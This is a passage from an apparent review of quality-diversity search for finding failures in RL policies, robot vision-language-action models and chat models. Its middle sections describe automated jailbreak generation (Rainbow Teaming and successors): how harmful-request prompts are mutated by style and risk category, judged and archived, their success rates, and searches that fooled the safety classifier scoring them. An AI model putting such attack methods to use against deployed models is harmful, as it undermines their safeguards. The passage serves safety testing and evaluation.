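Mazouni and colleagues conclude that final states alone are not enough to reveal diverse faults. Failures spread across many cells may not reveal diverse faults either. If the policy glides badly after every touchdown, a single repair might fix failures in dozens of cells. But if it mishandles each approach differently, it has several faults whose failures happen to end at the same edge. Neither measure can tell these cases apart, but retraining the policy on some of the failures and checking which others disappear could.

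### When one test has many descriptor values

All of these results come from simulations with the randomness switched off, so each test produced one run and one descriptor value. Mazouni and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the random seed means they can find only the faults that appear with that seed. In a random environment, the same test may pass once and fail the next time, and its descriptor value may change too.

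MAP-Elites works badly when repeated runs of the same test can give different results. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) points out that algorithms of this kind tend to keep "lucky" solutions, whose fitness is overestimated or whose descriptor value is unrepresentative. Suppose a spacecraft lands to the left of the pad in nine runs out of ten and to the right in one. If the search runs the test once and gets the rare landing, it files the test in a cell on the right. If that cell was empty, coverage goes up, but an engineer who repeats the test will usually see a landing on the left. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (2023) calls such archives "illusory" and compares them with corrected ones.

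The usual remedy is to run each candidate several times and use averages. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) separates two problems: estimating the expected fitness and descriptor of a solution, and estimating how much they vary from run to run. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) combines the two in one statement of the aim. For each cell C, find a solution x that

- maximises the expected fitness E[f(x)],
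- minimises the variance of each component of the descriptor d(x),
- and has an expected descriptor E[d(x)] that lies in C.

Search algorithms do not achieve the second aim automatically. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* describes a simple task in which all solutions have the same fitness but some have much noisier descriptors. The two approaches it compares both failed to select the steadier solutions, although an earlier method designed for this purpose succeeded.

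Averaging can also produce a value that matches none of the runs. If a spacecraft lands far to the left in half its runs and far to the right in the other half, its average position is the centre, where it never lands. The goal of low variance comes from robotics, where x is a controller that somebody wants to rely on. In testing, x is a situation and the variance reflects how the system under test handles it, so a situation in which a policy behaves differently every time may be what the tester is looking for.

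The journal article that followed in 2026, by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, uses this variation as the descriptor. A summary of Mazouni's doctoral thesis from OsloMet, a university in Oslo, explains that they run each test several times and place it in a behaviour space that covers the reliability of the policy and the consistency of its actions. These properties apply to any policy, so nobody has to design measures for a particular task. (AutoQD, a method for deriving descriptors automatically from what a policy does, has the same aim.)

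The article reports that quality-diversity search improved fault diversity without significantly reducing the number of faults found, and that it can work without knowledge of the task. The claim about the number of faults is more modest than in the 2024 study, where MAP-Elites found more faults than random testing on every task. The generic space also has drawbacks. Repeating each test ten times would reduce 5,000 runs to 500 different tests. From a cell for situations in which the policy is unreliable and inconsistent, an engineer can learn where to look, but not whether the spacecraft came down too fast or missed the pad.

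### Ball positions on a football pitch

A tester can avoid noisy descriptors by describing the starting situation instead of the run. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (MADRID), where they tested TiZero, a policy for simulated eleven-a-side football. Each test sets the starting positions of 20 players and the ball. The descriptor is the ball's starting position, recorded as one of 160 cells on the pitch. Chance can affect who scores, but not which cell a test belongs to.

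The archive has a third axis for the reference policy, another team that plays from the same positions. There are 51 of these: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots. Fitness is an estimate of regret, or how much better another policy could have done:

regret = V(reference against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero),

where V is 1 if the team named first scores, −1 if it concedes, and 0 if neither side scores. The researchers averaged the result over four repetitions. If the reference team scores from a position where TiZero playing itself gets no goal, the regret is 1. If both the reference team and TiZero concede, the regret is 0, so the search does not fill the archive with hopeless positions.

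A nominally weaker team did better than TiZero in about 90% of the situations MADRID produced. The search found such situations all over the pitch, with the highest regret mostly near the goal the reference team was attacking. Samvelyan and colleagues looked at the plays with the highest regret and found that TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal without pressure, and struggled to tackle opponents who ran slowly with the ball.

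None of these mistakes is a dimension of the archive. Using the ball's position as a descriptor spread the search across the pitch, which helped to expose the mistakes but did not group them by type, so a single error in handling the offside rule could fill dozens of cells.

### Descriptors from inside a robot model

Vision-language-action models control robots by taking camera images and a written instruction and outputting movements. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests three of these models on ten simulated tasks, such as picking up the bowl next to a plate. Its method, Q-DEG, keeps the instruction fixed and changes the scene. Each test consists of 25 numbers that set colours and the positions of the objects, camera and light. If a change makes the scene no longer match the instruction, for example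 by moving the bowl away from the plate, a repair step finds the smallest correction that makes it match again.

Zhao and colleagues could have used some of these 25 numbers as the descriptor. They chose the model's internal activity instead, in four steps:

1. Record the activations of the last hidden layer before the model produces an action, at the very start of a run.
2. Average them over four runs in the same scene. This gives a vector of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model.
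3. Reduce the vector to two numbers by principal component analysis.
4. Use the two numbers as coordinates on a grid of 100 by 100 cells.

They describe the vector as the model's "first impression" of the scene. They chose it because earlier work on detecting failures had found that such activations carry rich information about a model's processing, and that nearby activations tend to go with similar behaviour. The descriptor is specific to the system under test, but it reflects that system's state before the model has moved the robot.

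One of the models, π0.5, starts each action from random noise, which would have shifted the activations even when the scene stayed the same. To prevent this, the model was run again from a fixed starting value, only to compute the descriptor.

Fitness is the share of the four runs that fail, but a scene in which all four fail scores 0. This steers the search towards scenes that are hard but possible, and leaves only four values: 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With so many ties, comparing a new scene with the best one in its cell would give little guidance. Q-DEG therefore keeps a threshold t for each cell, starting at 0, and rewards a scene by its fitness minus t. If the fitness f is above the threshold, the threshold then moves a tenth of the way towards it:

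new t = 0.9 · t + 0.1 · f.

A scene with a fitness of 0.75 in a new cell gets a reward of 0.75 and raises the cell's threshold to 0.075. The next scene with the same fitness in that cell gets a reward of 0.675. The search can keep sampling a promising cell for a while, but the reward shrinks.

### What the robot tests found

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random changes to the scene and with a search that only maximised failure, giving each method 3,200 runs per model. All three methods found hundreds of scenes in which a model sometimes failed, although the models succeeded on 96% to 98% of the unchanged tasks. On two models, the failure-only search found about as many such scenes as Q-DEG, but they clustered around a few arrangements. On π0.5, the most robust model, Q-DEG also found more such scenes, probably because its varied archive gave it more starting points.

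To measure variety, the researchers used DINOv2, an image-recognition network, to compare pictures of the scenes. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied on all three models. Q-DEG did not use this measure in its search, so the result is stronger evidence of variety than coverage of its own grid would be. But the measure compares how scenes look, so it can't show whether the robot failed in different ways.

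A more practical check was to retrain each model on its own successful runs in the difficult scenes. The table gives average success rates over the ordinary tasks and over new scenes from all three methods:

| Model | Before retraining | Random changes | Search for failure alone | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52% | 49% | 46% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61% | 70% | 65% | 79% |
| π0.5 | 67% | 69% | 79% | 81% |

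Retraining on Q-DEG's scenes gave the best average for every model, although for π0.5 the lead over the search for failure alone was less than two percentage points. It also lowered success on the ordinary tasks by 2 to 7 points.

These results support searching for variety, but they do not show that internal activations are the best descriptor, because neither of the other methods used a descriptor. A version of Q-DEG that spread its tests over, say, camera angle and object position would have tested that. Reducing the activations to two dimensions is another weakness, because the two numbers keep only about 50% of the variance, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rest may include task-relevant information.

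A related study, *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation...* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, March 2026), kept the scene fixed and reworded the instruction. Its descriptor, the style of wording, is one that people can read. The archive has eight cells, one for each style, such as slang, rare vocabulary or needless adverbs, and a language model assigns each instruction to a cell. Fitness is p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate, so it peaks when the robot succeeds half the time. An engineer can see from such an archive that a robot follows "push coke can" but fails when the same request uses overly formal words.

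These eight styles are useful only where the robot's behaviour depends on the wording. Srikanth and colleagues also tried the set of tasks that Zhao and colleagues later used, and found that the models could solve them from the camera image alone, because each starting scene was paired with only one task. They left those tasks out of their main experiments.

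## Red-teaming language models on a grid of named categories

In the robot study with eight styles of wording, a language model read each finished instruction and classified its style. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method for red-teaming chat models, instead chooses a style first, asks a language model for a prompt in that style, and files the result under that style without checking whether it fits.

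A descriptor of this kind is prescribed, meaning that it records what the search requested. A measured descriptor records what a person, a formula or a model found in the finished test. The difference did not matter in the football tests, because the simulator puts the ball exactly where the test specifies. It matters with a language model, which may not write in the requested style.

### Choosing the cell before writing the prompt

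Rainbow Teaming adapts MAP-Elites to prompts. Its archive for safety testing has ten risk categories on one axis, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles on the other, which are general ways of phrasing a harmful request. This makes 100 cells with one prompt each. An iteration has six steps:

1. Pick a parent prompt at random from the archive.
2. Pick a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
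3. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the parent twice, first for the risk category of the target cell and then for its style.
4. Discard the new prompt if it shares too much wording with its parent.
5. Send it to the system under test and collect the response.
6. Have another language model, the judge, compare this response with the response to the prompt already in the cell. If the new response is more harmful, the new prompt takes the cell.

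The preference in the second step relies on Llama Guard, a classifier that estimates the probability F that a response is unsafe. The chance of picking a cell is proportional to

e^(−F/t),

with t set to 0.1. (The published pseudocode leaves out the minus sign, but the stated preference for weak cells requires it.) A cell with F = 0.2 is therefore about 1,100 times as likely to be the next target as a cell with F = 0.9.

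Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the cell in advance. It removes the need for a classifier, which could sort prompts into the wrong cells. It prevents the search from missing categories that the mutator would rarely produce on its own. It also reduces the iterations wasted on cells that already hold effective prompts.

### What the 92% success rate measures

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the archived prompts drew responses that GPT-4 classified as unsafe from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. The rate was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Each archive held 100 prompts, one per cell, so these rates are also the failure coverage. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are of historical interest.

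The researchers compared the method with two simpler versions. One wrote new prompts from scratch instead of altering stored ones, and the other altered prompts only within their own cell. Both had lower success rates on Llama 2-chat 7B, which supports the archive's premise that a prompt for one kind of harm is a useful starting point for another.

A search can have a high success rate on broad categories and still be unable to obtain a particular harmful response. A cell for fraud counts as a failure of the model if any one request about fraud succeeds, so the search only has to find the easiest. Samvelyan and colleagues also replaced the ten risk categories with 100 specific harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark and generated 1,000 prompts, ten for each request. With four attempts per prompt, 66 prompts succeeded according to Llama Guard, covering 41 of the 100 requests. According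 to the benchmark's own classifier, only 8 succeeded, covering 7 requests. The search had ten times as many cells to fill, which may explain part of the drop, but narrower categories are also harder to satisfy.

They also used the archives to repair a model. They collected 1,500 prompts in 15 archives and trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. On the prompts in the other three, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the rate reached 39%. The second search is the harder test because the held-out prompts came from searches against the old model. It also shows that a model can almost never fail on one set of prompts covering 100 cells and still fail on many new prompts in the same cells.

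### Labels that no one checks

Suppose the search requests a prompt about fraud in style B and gives the mutator a parent in style A, but the mutator keeps too much of the parent and the new prompt is still in style A. Rainbow Teaming files this prompt under style B. With a measured descriptor, it would compete in the cell for style A, and the cell for style B would stay empty. If the misfiled prompt works well, it may stay in the style B cell, because a later prompt that really is in style B has to draw a more harmful response to replace it. A developer who reads the archive would conclude that the model is weak against style B and might train it against the wrong style.

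More evidence supports the risk category labels than the style labels. Llama Guard counts a response as a failure only if it violates the risk category assigned to the prompt. By this stricter measure, the attack success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B was 95%, so most prompts drew a response in the intended category. Samvelyan and colleagues do not describe a similar check for the style labels.

Categories can also overlap, so a single prompt may fit several cells. The filter in the fourth step is meant to keep the search from copying one effective prompt across the archive. It uses BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and discards about 24% of new prompts. Removing the filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the average overlap between prompts in the archive from 0.42 to 0.79. The archive without the filter would have looked better to someone who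 checked only the grid. Other methods compare embeddings instead of word overlap, and *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that has no grid and groups prompts by the compatibility of their text.

A later study, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), uses models to classify prompts on both axes of a grid with 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. A newer version of Llama Guard assigns the risk category from the prompt and the response, and a general language model assigns the style from the prompt. Measured this way, Rainbow Teaming covered 40% of the cells on Llama-3.1-8B, 46% on Qwen2.5-7B and 66% on Gemma-2-9B.

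The models that assign the labels also make mistakes and must choose a single style for a prompt that mixes two, so these figures are not a count of mislabelled prompts. If an archive held one prompt for each of the 154 cells and someone relabelled them at random, they would still cover about 63% of the cells. Coverage of 40% or 46% would therefore mean that the measured labels were concentrated in a few categories and styles, even though the search had requested all of them.

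Wang and colleagues also request a cell in advance, but they train their prompt-writing models to hit it. The reward for a prompt x written for risk category c and style s is the average, over the responses y, of

P(c given x and y) · P(s given x) · P(unsafe given x and y).

A prompt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 earns their product, 0.36. If the style is wrong and its probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the reward drops to 0.072, even if the response is harmful. The method covered 96% to 98% of the cells on the three models.

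The same models supplied the rewards and the final labels, so training could have taught the prompt writers to produce prompts that score well only with those models. To test this, Wang and colleagues had a different language model reassign the styles. Their method's QD-score fell by 2% to 10% but was still the highest. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one model's quirks, though two language models may mislabel a style in the same way. Wang and colleagues propose using human feedback to test the style labels in future work.

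### Fixed categories and one prompt per cell

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the archive. People fix its categories in advance, as with any hand-designed descriptor, and the number of prompts depends on the size of the grid. Both limits also appear in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on Rainbow Teaming.

The second limit matters most to people who want training data. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used an archive of 10 risk categories by 12 styles, which gave 120 prompts per run. It needed 800, so it had to repeat the search.

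*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit by keeping every prompt whose score passes a threshold instead of only the best one in each cell. On one model, this produced 10,418 different prompts on average, compared with 100 from Rainbow Teaming. The paper reports about the same variety of wording for both methods, but it measures this on a version of its archive cut down to one prompt per cell, so the result does not show how varied the 10,418 prompts are. The categories remain fixed, and the search still files each prompt under the cell it was generated for.

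### When the search fools the model that scores it

In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, Samvelyan recalls that the first version of Rainbow Teaming used a classifier's probability of "unsafe" as fitness. The search found prompts that made the system under test respond unsafely, but it also found prompts that led the classifier to label safe responses as unsafe. The archive filled up with these prompts, which did not work. Samvelyan's team then switched to a judge that compares pairs of responses, which proved harder to exploit.

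An experiment in the 2024 paper fits this account. One version of the search used Llama Guard's score as fitness, and the other used the comparing judge. The Llama Guard version did better when Llama Guard evaluated the results but worse when GPT-4 did, which suggests that it had optimised for Llama Guard's scoring in particular. It also soon reached the maximum score of 1 in many cells. After that, no new prompt could score higher in those cells, so the archive hardly changed. A comparison has no maximum, so the version with the judge kept replacing prompts.

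A judge that makes comparisons can still be wrong, and so can the classifier that evaluates the final archive. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that elicit help with cyberattacks, an automatic evaluator counted every prompt in the archives as successful, while human experts put the success rate between 80% and 94%, depending on the model. Dang and colleagues returned to using a classifier's probability as fitness because it is faster to compute for many prompts at once. They evaluated the results with a larger classifier from the same family, so an exploit that fools the smaller classifier might also fool the larger one.

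A search can exploit the model that assigns cells as well as the one that assigns fitness. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for programming puzzles that require different combinations of skills. One language model writes a puzzle for a requested combination, and another labels the skills needed to solve it. In early experiments, the first model wrote simple puzzles but listed the requested skills in the accompanying descriptions, and the second model based its labels on those descriptions. According to Dharna and colleagues, this filled most cells, so the collection looked varied when it was not. Pourcel and colleagues fixed the problem by generating the description separately, without any mention of the requested skills.

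Measuring a descriptor therefore helps only if the measurement does not depend on the request. Rainbow Teaming has no labelling model that could be fooled, but mislabelled prompts get into its archive anyway.

### Two continuous axes scored by a language model

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) replace the named categories with two scores between 0 and 1, one for how indirect a prompt's request is and one for how much authority is claimed in its context. GPT-5-Mini assigns both scores. The researchers divide each scale into 25 intervals, which makes 625 cells, and run MAP-Elites with 15,000 queries per model.

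Both axes describe the prompt. (A caption in the paper suggests that the descriptor comes from the response, but the definitions do not.) Two prompts in neighbouring cells are similar in indirectness and claimed authority, and the responses may have nothing in common. Nor is the kind of harm an axis. Two judge models score each response for ten kinds of harm, and the fitness is the highest of the ten scores:

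fitness = max(score for harm 1, …, score for harm 10).

A cell counts as failing if its fitness is above 0.5, so a map full of failing cells could contain one kind of harm or all ten. Rainbow Teaming at least uses its grid to target each risk category separately.

Continuous scales avoid forcing a prompt into one category, but they need a scorer that uses the scale evenly. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) reports this difficulty with a language model that rated short stories on scales such as tragic to happy endings. Equal steps in the model's scores did not match equal changes in the stories, so the researchers made the cells narrower towards the ends of the scale. Munshi and colleagues use equal intervals of 0.04 and report no human check of the scores.

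Round scores could create false patterns on such a fine grid. If GPT-5-Mini gave only multiples of 0.05, no prompt could score between 0.36 and 0.40, between 0.56 and 0.60, or between 0.76 and 0.80. Munshi and colleagues report narrow bands of less harmful responses from Llama-3-8B at authority scores of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, and interpret them as a property of that model. The bands lie close to those three gaps, so the scorer's rounding may have produced them. However, some scores must not have been multiples of 0.05, because the highest coverage in the study is slightly more than such multiples would allow.

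### Filled cells and failing cells

Munshi and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with several existing methods, including PAIR, in which an attacking language model repeatedly refines a prompt. PAIR does not use the grid, so they placed its prompts there afterwards.

| System under test | Search | Filled cells (coverage) | Failing cells (failure coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MAP-Elites | 394 (63%) | 370 (59%) |
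| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 384 (61%) | 291 (47%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MAP-Elites | 227 (36%) | 146 (23%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PAIR | 395 (63%) | 73 (12%) |
| GPT-5-Mini | MAP-Elites | 452 (72%) | 0 |
| GPT-5-Mini | PAIR | 366 (59%) | 0 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled many more cells than MAP-Elites but found only half as many failing ones. PAIR's prompts varied widely in indirectness and claimed authority, covering 63% of the grid, but the responses in most of those cells stayed below the threshold for failure. As in the comparisons on DeepHyperion's map, counting failing cells favours the method designed to fill the grid, here MAP-Elites.

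On GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 72% of the possible combinations of the two properties, and the judges found no response above the threshold. This is better evidence of safety than the same result from a handful of cells, but it does not cover the empty 28% or prompts that differ from the stored ones in some other way. High coverage in general is weak evidence that a search has missed nothing.

Coverage ranged from 36% to 72% across models, though it should not depend much on the model if the descriptor only describes prompts. The minimum fitness for filling an empty cell may explain the difference. The paper lists it as 0.05, which seems to mean that the search discards a prompt if the response scores lower. GPT-OSS-20B gave many responses that scored close to zero, so the search may have tried prompts for some of its empty cells and discarded them because the model responded safely. On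 GPT-5-Mini, most scores were close to 0.47, so nearly every prompt could enter an empty cell.

Those scores are themselves odd. Every method reached a peak of exactly 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini, including random prompts. The settings mention an equal weighting of the judges' votes and their probabilities, which suggests a formula such as

score = ½ · (share of judges voting "unsafe") + ½ · (average probability).

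With no unsafe votes, the score could not exceed 0.5, so the ceiling that Munshi and colleagues attribute to strong alignment may come partly from the formula. A score of 0.47 with no unsafe votes would also require an average probability of 0.94, which makes sense if the judges reported their confidence in the verdict "safe", but not if they reported the probability of harm. The paper does not state the formula, so this is a guess. If it is right, 0.47 does not indicate a moderately harmful response, though the finding that no cell failed would not change.

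The same scores distort the QD-score, which was 213 for GPT-5-Mini and 166 for GPT-OSS-20B. The search therefore appears more successful on GPT-5-Mini, which had no failing cells, than on GPT-OSS-20B, which had 146. This happens because GPT-5-Mini's 452 cells at about 0.47 add up to more than GPT-OSS-20B's 227 cells at about 0.73.

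## Grids and centroid partitions when behaviour has many dimensions

Two scales of 25 intervals each, as on Munshi and colleagues' map, make 625 cells. A third scale of the same fineness would raise the number to 15,625, and five scales would make almost ten million. In general, cutting each of d dimensions into b intervals gives

number of cells = b^d.

Even a very coarse grid becomes too large to store as dimensions are added. Recording a car's position at 25 moments of a drive takes 50 numbers. If each number's range is split into only two intervals, the grid has 2^50 (about 1.13 × 10^15) cells, and Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues calculate that the pointers to them alone would take up 4 petabytes of memory.

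A grid with millions of cells makes the search less effective long before memory runs out. New candidates often land in empty cells and enter the archive however poor they are, so MAP-Elites picks parents at random from an ever larger and weaker collection.

### Cells around a fixed number of centres

Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, let the user choose the number of cells, k, directly. Their algorithm, CVT-MAP-Elites, takes its name from the centroidal Voronoi tessellation, a division of space into regions around points that each lie at the centre of their own region. It builds the cells before the search starts:

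1. Draw many random points from the box formed by the lowest and highest value of each dimension.
2. Choose k random points as provisional centres, or centroids.
3. Assign every point from the first step to its nearest centroid, then move each centroid to the average of its points.
4. Repeat the third step until the centroids are well spread.

TopoMap applied the same K-means clustering to a dataset, but here the data are random points. The search then runs like ordinary MAP-Elites, except that each candidate goes into the cell of the nearest centroid. Memory use depends on k and no longer grows exponentially with d.

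### A maze and a six-legged robot

Vassiliades and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated robot in a maze, with 5,000 cells and 200,000 evaluations per run. The descriptor recorded the robot's position at between 1 and 500 moments, which gave 2 to 1,000 dimensions. An ordinary grid fit in memory only up to 20 dimensions.

One test reran the stored controllers in 16 versions of the maze, each with only one route to the goal left open, to check whether the archives held different routes. In most of these mazes, the best controller from a typical archive came within 2 units of the goal, in an arena 1,000 units wide. This was true of both algorithms and all descriptors, so even the 1,000-dimensional descriptor had little advantage over using the robot's final position. With 2 dimensions, 2% of stored controllers came within 20 units of the goal, compared with 3% to 4% with 50 or more.

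The second experiment produced a clear difference. The researchers searched for fast gaits for a six-legged robot, then removed one leg at a time to see whether the archive contained a gait that still worked. The table gives the median speed, in metres per second, of the fastest stored gait, first for the intact robot and then averaged over the six kinds of damage. CVT-MAP-Elites always had 10,000 cells.

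| Dimensions | What the descriptor records | Cells in the grid | Speed with the grid | Speed with centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Share of time each foot touches the ground | 15,625 | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.47 / 0.33 |
| 12 | Timing of 12 joints | 531,441 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.45 / 0.31 |
| 24 | Timing and range of movement of 12 joints | 16.8 million | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.44 / 0.32 |
| 36 | All settings of the controller | too many to store | – | 0.44 / 0.32 |

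The centroids' advantage seems to come from having fewer cells, not from the cells' shape. When Vassiliades and colleagues raised the number of centroids to 100,000 in six dimensions, the gaits their method found were slower too. With six dimensions and similar numbers of cells, the grid did slightly better, with 21% of its gaits reaching 0.2 metres per second on a damaged robot, compared with 13% for the centroids.

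The three longer descriptors also consist of controller settings, so they describe the input rather than how the robot walked. The experiment shows that a search can still find fast gaits with a long descriptor, but it doesn't show whether the archive then distinguishes more kinds of walking. Arithmetic suggests that it can't distinguish many.

### What 10,000 cells can tell apart

A grid with k cells in d dimensions has k^(1/d) divisions per axis. For 10,000 cells, this works out as follows:

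| Dimensions | Equivalent divisions per axis |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 6 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 1.2 |

With 20 dimensions, a grid of 10,000 cells can cut only 13 of the axes in half, leaving the other seven undivided. Two failures that differ only along those seven axes would share a cell, and the search would discard the milder one.

Centroids spread this loss over all the axes instead of removing it. Suppose every measure runs from 0 to 1. No cell can be more compact than a ball of the same volume, so a random point in 20 dimensions lies on average at least 0.72 from the nearest of 10,000 centroids, however well they are placed. In two dimensions, the figure can be as low as 0.004. If one car enters a bend at the maximum speed on the scale and another at half that speed, and their other 19 measures agree, the two failures are only 0.5 apart. That is less than the distance from a typical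 test to its nearest centroid, so the partition may well put both failures in the same cell.

Large cells also make it harder to find new ones. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis point out that a search that alters existing solutions may need a big change to get from one cell to the next. Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on CMA-MAE in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*. CMA-MAE, like Q-DEG in the robot tests, rewards candidates for exceeding a threshold stored in their cell. On a ten-dimensional benchmark with 10,000 cells, the 540 candidates it generated each round eventually landed in only 30 different cells. Candidates with the same fitness in the same cell earn the same reward, so the search had no basis for favouring those that led towards unexplored cells.

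The paper's method, Discount Model Search, replaces the separate thresholds with a neural network that estimates a threshold for every point in the space, so two candidates in the same cell can earn different rewards. On the same benchmark, coverage rose from 7% to 89%. The benchmark is artificial, designed so that most candidates land near the middle of the behaviour space. The new search explores better, but its archive still keeps only one candidate per cell, so it still merges distinct failures that fall in the same cell.

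### Cells that no test can fill

CVT-MAP-Elites spreads its centroids over the whole box, but a system may be able to produce only a small part of it. Suppose a tester records the lowest, median and highest speed of a car during a drive. These three numbers must be in ascending order, which rules out five sixths of the box. If the tester records five quantities this way, the box has 15 dimensions and the possible share drops to (1/6)^5, or 1 in 7,776. Of 10,000 evenly spread centroids, about one would describe a drive that could happen. Real drives would still land in other cells, because each is assigned to its nearest centroid, but those centroids would describe them poorly.

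Vassiliades and colleagues had this problem in their maze experiment, where the robot moves at most 2 units per time step, so a list of random positions is almost never a path it could follow. They drew their sample points from paths that respected the speed limit instead, and regard this as a key reason the method worked in 1,000 dimensions. They advise against the basic method when many combinations of values are impossible or the bounds are unknown. People testing a language model or a driving system rarely have such a simple rule for which combinations can occur.

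Coverage counts unreachable cells as gaps, so it can rank two searches in the wrong order. If tests can reach only 2,000 of 10,000 cells and a search fills 1,800 of them, its coverage is 18%, even though it has filled 90% of the reachable cells. A search that fills 20% of a space where every cell is reachable would score slightly higher.

A stronger search can show that some empty cells were reachable. On the ten-dimensional benchmark, Discount Model Search filled most of the cells CMA-MAE had left empty, so most of those gaps were failures of CMA-MAE's search. But no number of unsuccessful tests proves that a cell is unreachable.

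Coverage is especially misleading when the number of dimensions changes. In the maze, the share of grid cells filled dropped from 72% in 2 dimensions to 0.5% in 20, while the number of filled cells rose from about 3,600 to about 5,000. On one family of benchmarks from Tjanaka and colleagues, plain MAP-Elites filled 51% of 10,000 cells in 2 dimensions, 2% in 10, 36% in 20 and 41% in 50. The rise after 10 dimensions probably comes from the benchmark, which always has 100 parameters. With more dimensions, each one depends on fewer parameters, so its extreme values are easier to reach.

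For this reason, Vassiliades and colleagues compared descriptors using the blocked mazes and missing legs rather than coverage. Distance-based measures, such as the covering radius (how far any point in the space can be from the nearest stored test), also avoid counting cells.

Another way to avoid impossible cells is to take the centroids from examples. Tjanaka and colleagues used 10,000 landscape photographs as centroids and searched for portraits of hikers to suit each landscape. Discount Model Search filled 3.8% of these cells and two versions of MAP-Elites filled 5.1% and 7.5%, though the differences were not statistically significant. The MAP-Elites versions used inputs far outside the image generator's training range, and the penalties for this gave them large negative QD-scores. A test generator could similarly raise its coverage by using scenes that its simulator cannot represent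 properly.

### Distances and boundaries

Centroid cells depend on the distance between descriptors, and distances become more alike as dimensions are added. For two random points in a box with sides of length 1,

average distance ≈ √(d/6),

while the standard deviation stays at about 0.24. In 20 dimensions, the standard deviation is 13% of the average distance. In 1,000 dimensions it is 2%, so the nearest centroid is hardly nearer than many others. This assumes that the measures vary independently. Successive positions on a path do not, which makes the problem milder.

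Vassiliades and colleagues repeated some experiments with a distance that preserves more contrast:

dist(x, y) = (|x₁ − y₁|^p + … + |x_d − y_d|^p)^(1/p), with p = 0.5 instead of the usual 2.

It made no significant difference to how well the archives worked when mazes were blocked or legs were missing. So the loss of contrast hardly harmed performance in these tasks, but the researchers did not check whether the cells grouped behaviours that a person would call similar.

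Finding the nearest centroid also takes longer, because the usual shortcuts for this search stop working in many dimensions. In Tjanaka and colleagues' benchmarks, MAP-Elites took 39 seconds with a two-dimensional grid and 75 minutes with centroids in 50 dimensions.

The tester also has to set the boundaries before seeing any results. If the scale for how far a car strays from its lane ends at 1 metre, failures of 1.5 and 5 metres fall into the same outermost interval, and if their other measures match, the archive keeps only one. If the scale ends at 100 metres, nearly every failure falls into the first interval. Janmohamed and Cully (2025), in *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*, warn that an archive with wrong bounds can fail to capture the full range of solutions.

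Some algorithms adjust the cells during the search. MAP-Elites with sliding boundaries moves the edges of its intervals to follow the solutions found so far, and Cluster-Elites moves its centroids. This can put two stored tests into one cell, so the algorithm must drop one. Coverage figures from before and after an adjustment also refer to different cells.

A tester can instead compress the measures into a few dimensions with a learned encoder, but must then consider what information the encoder keeps. The alternatives below keep all the measures and change the archive.

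### Archives that use a distance threshold

An unstructured archive has no cells or outer bounds. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) gives the rule for admitting a candidate x whose nearest neighbour in the archive is y:

- if dist(x, y) is greater than a threshold l, add x;
- otherwise, let x replace y only if this improves the collection, through higher fitness or greater novelty.

Each stored test therefore occupies the region around it, and the archive grows as tests reveal new behaviour. Janmohamed and Cully tried this kind of archive on five robot control tasks. It was competitive with grids on established tasks and did better where the bounds were unknown. However, their tasks had several competing objectives, and the archive kept a set of solutions with different trade-offs in each neighbourhood, so the results are only indirect evidence for tests ranked by a single fitness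 score.

The threshold is difficult to set. If it is too large, few tests get in. If it is too small, newcomers face no competition and weak tests fill the archive. Janmohamed and Cully describe a rule that adjusts the threshold to keep the archive near a target size N:

new l = l · [1 + c · (current size − N)].

With c = 0.00005, a target of 10,000 and a current size of 12,000, the threshold rises by 10%. The rule limits memory use, but it also changes what counts as different during the search. The final number of tests then mostly reflects the chosen target.

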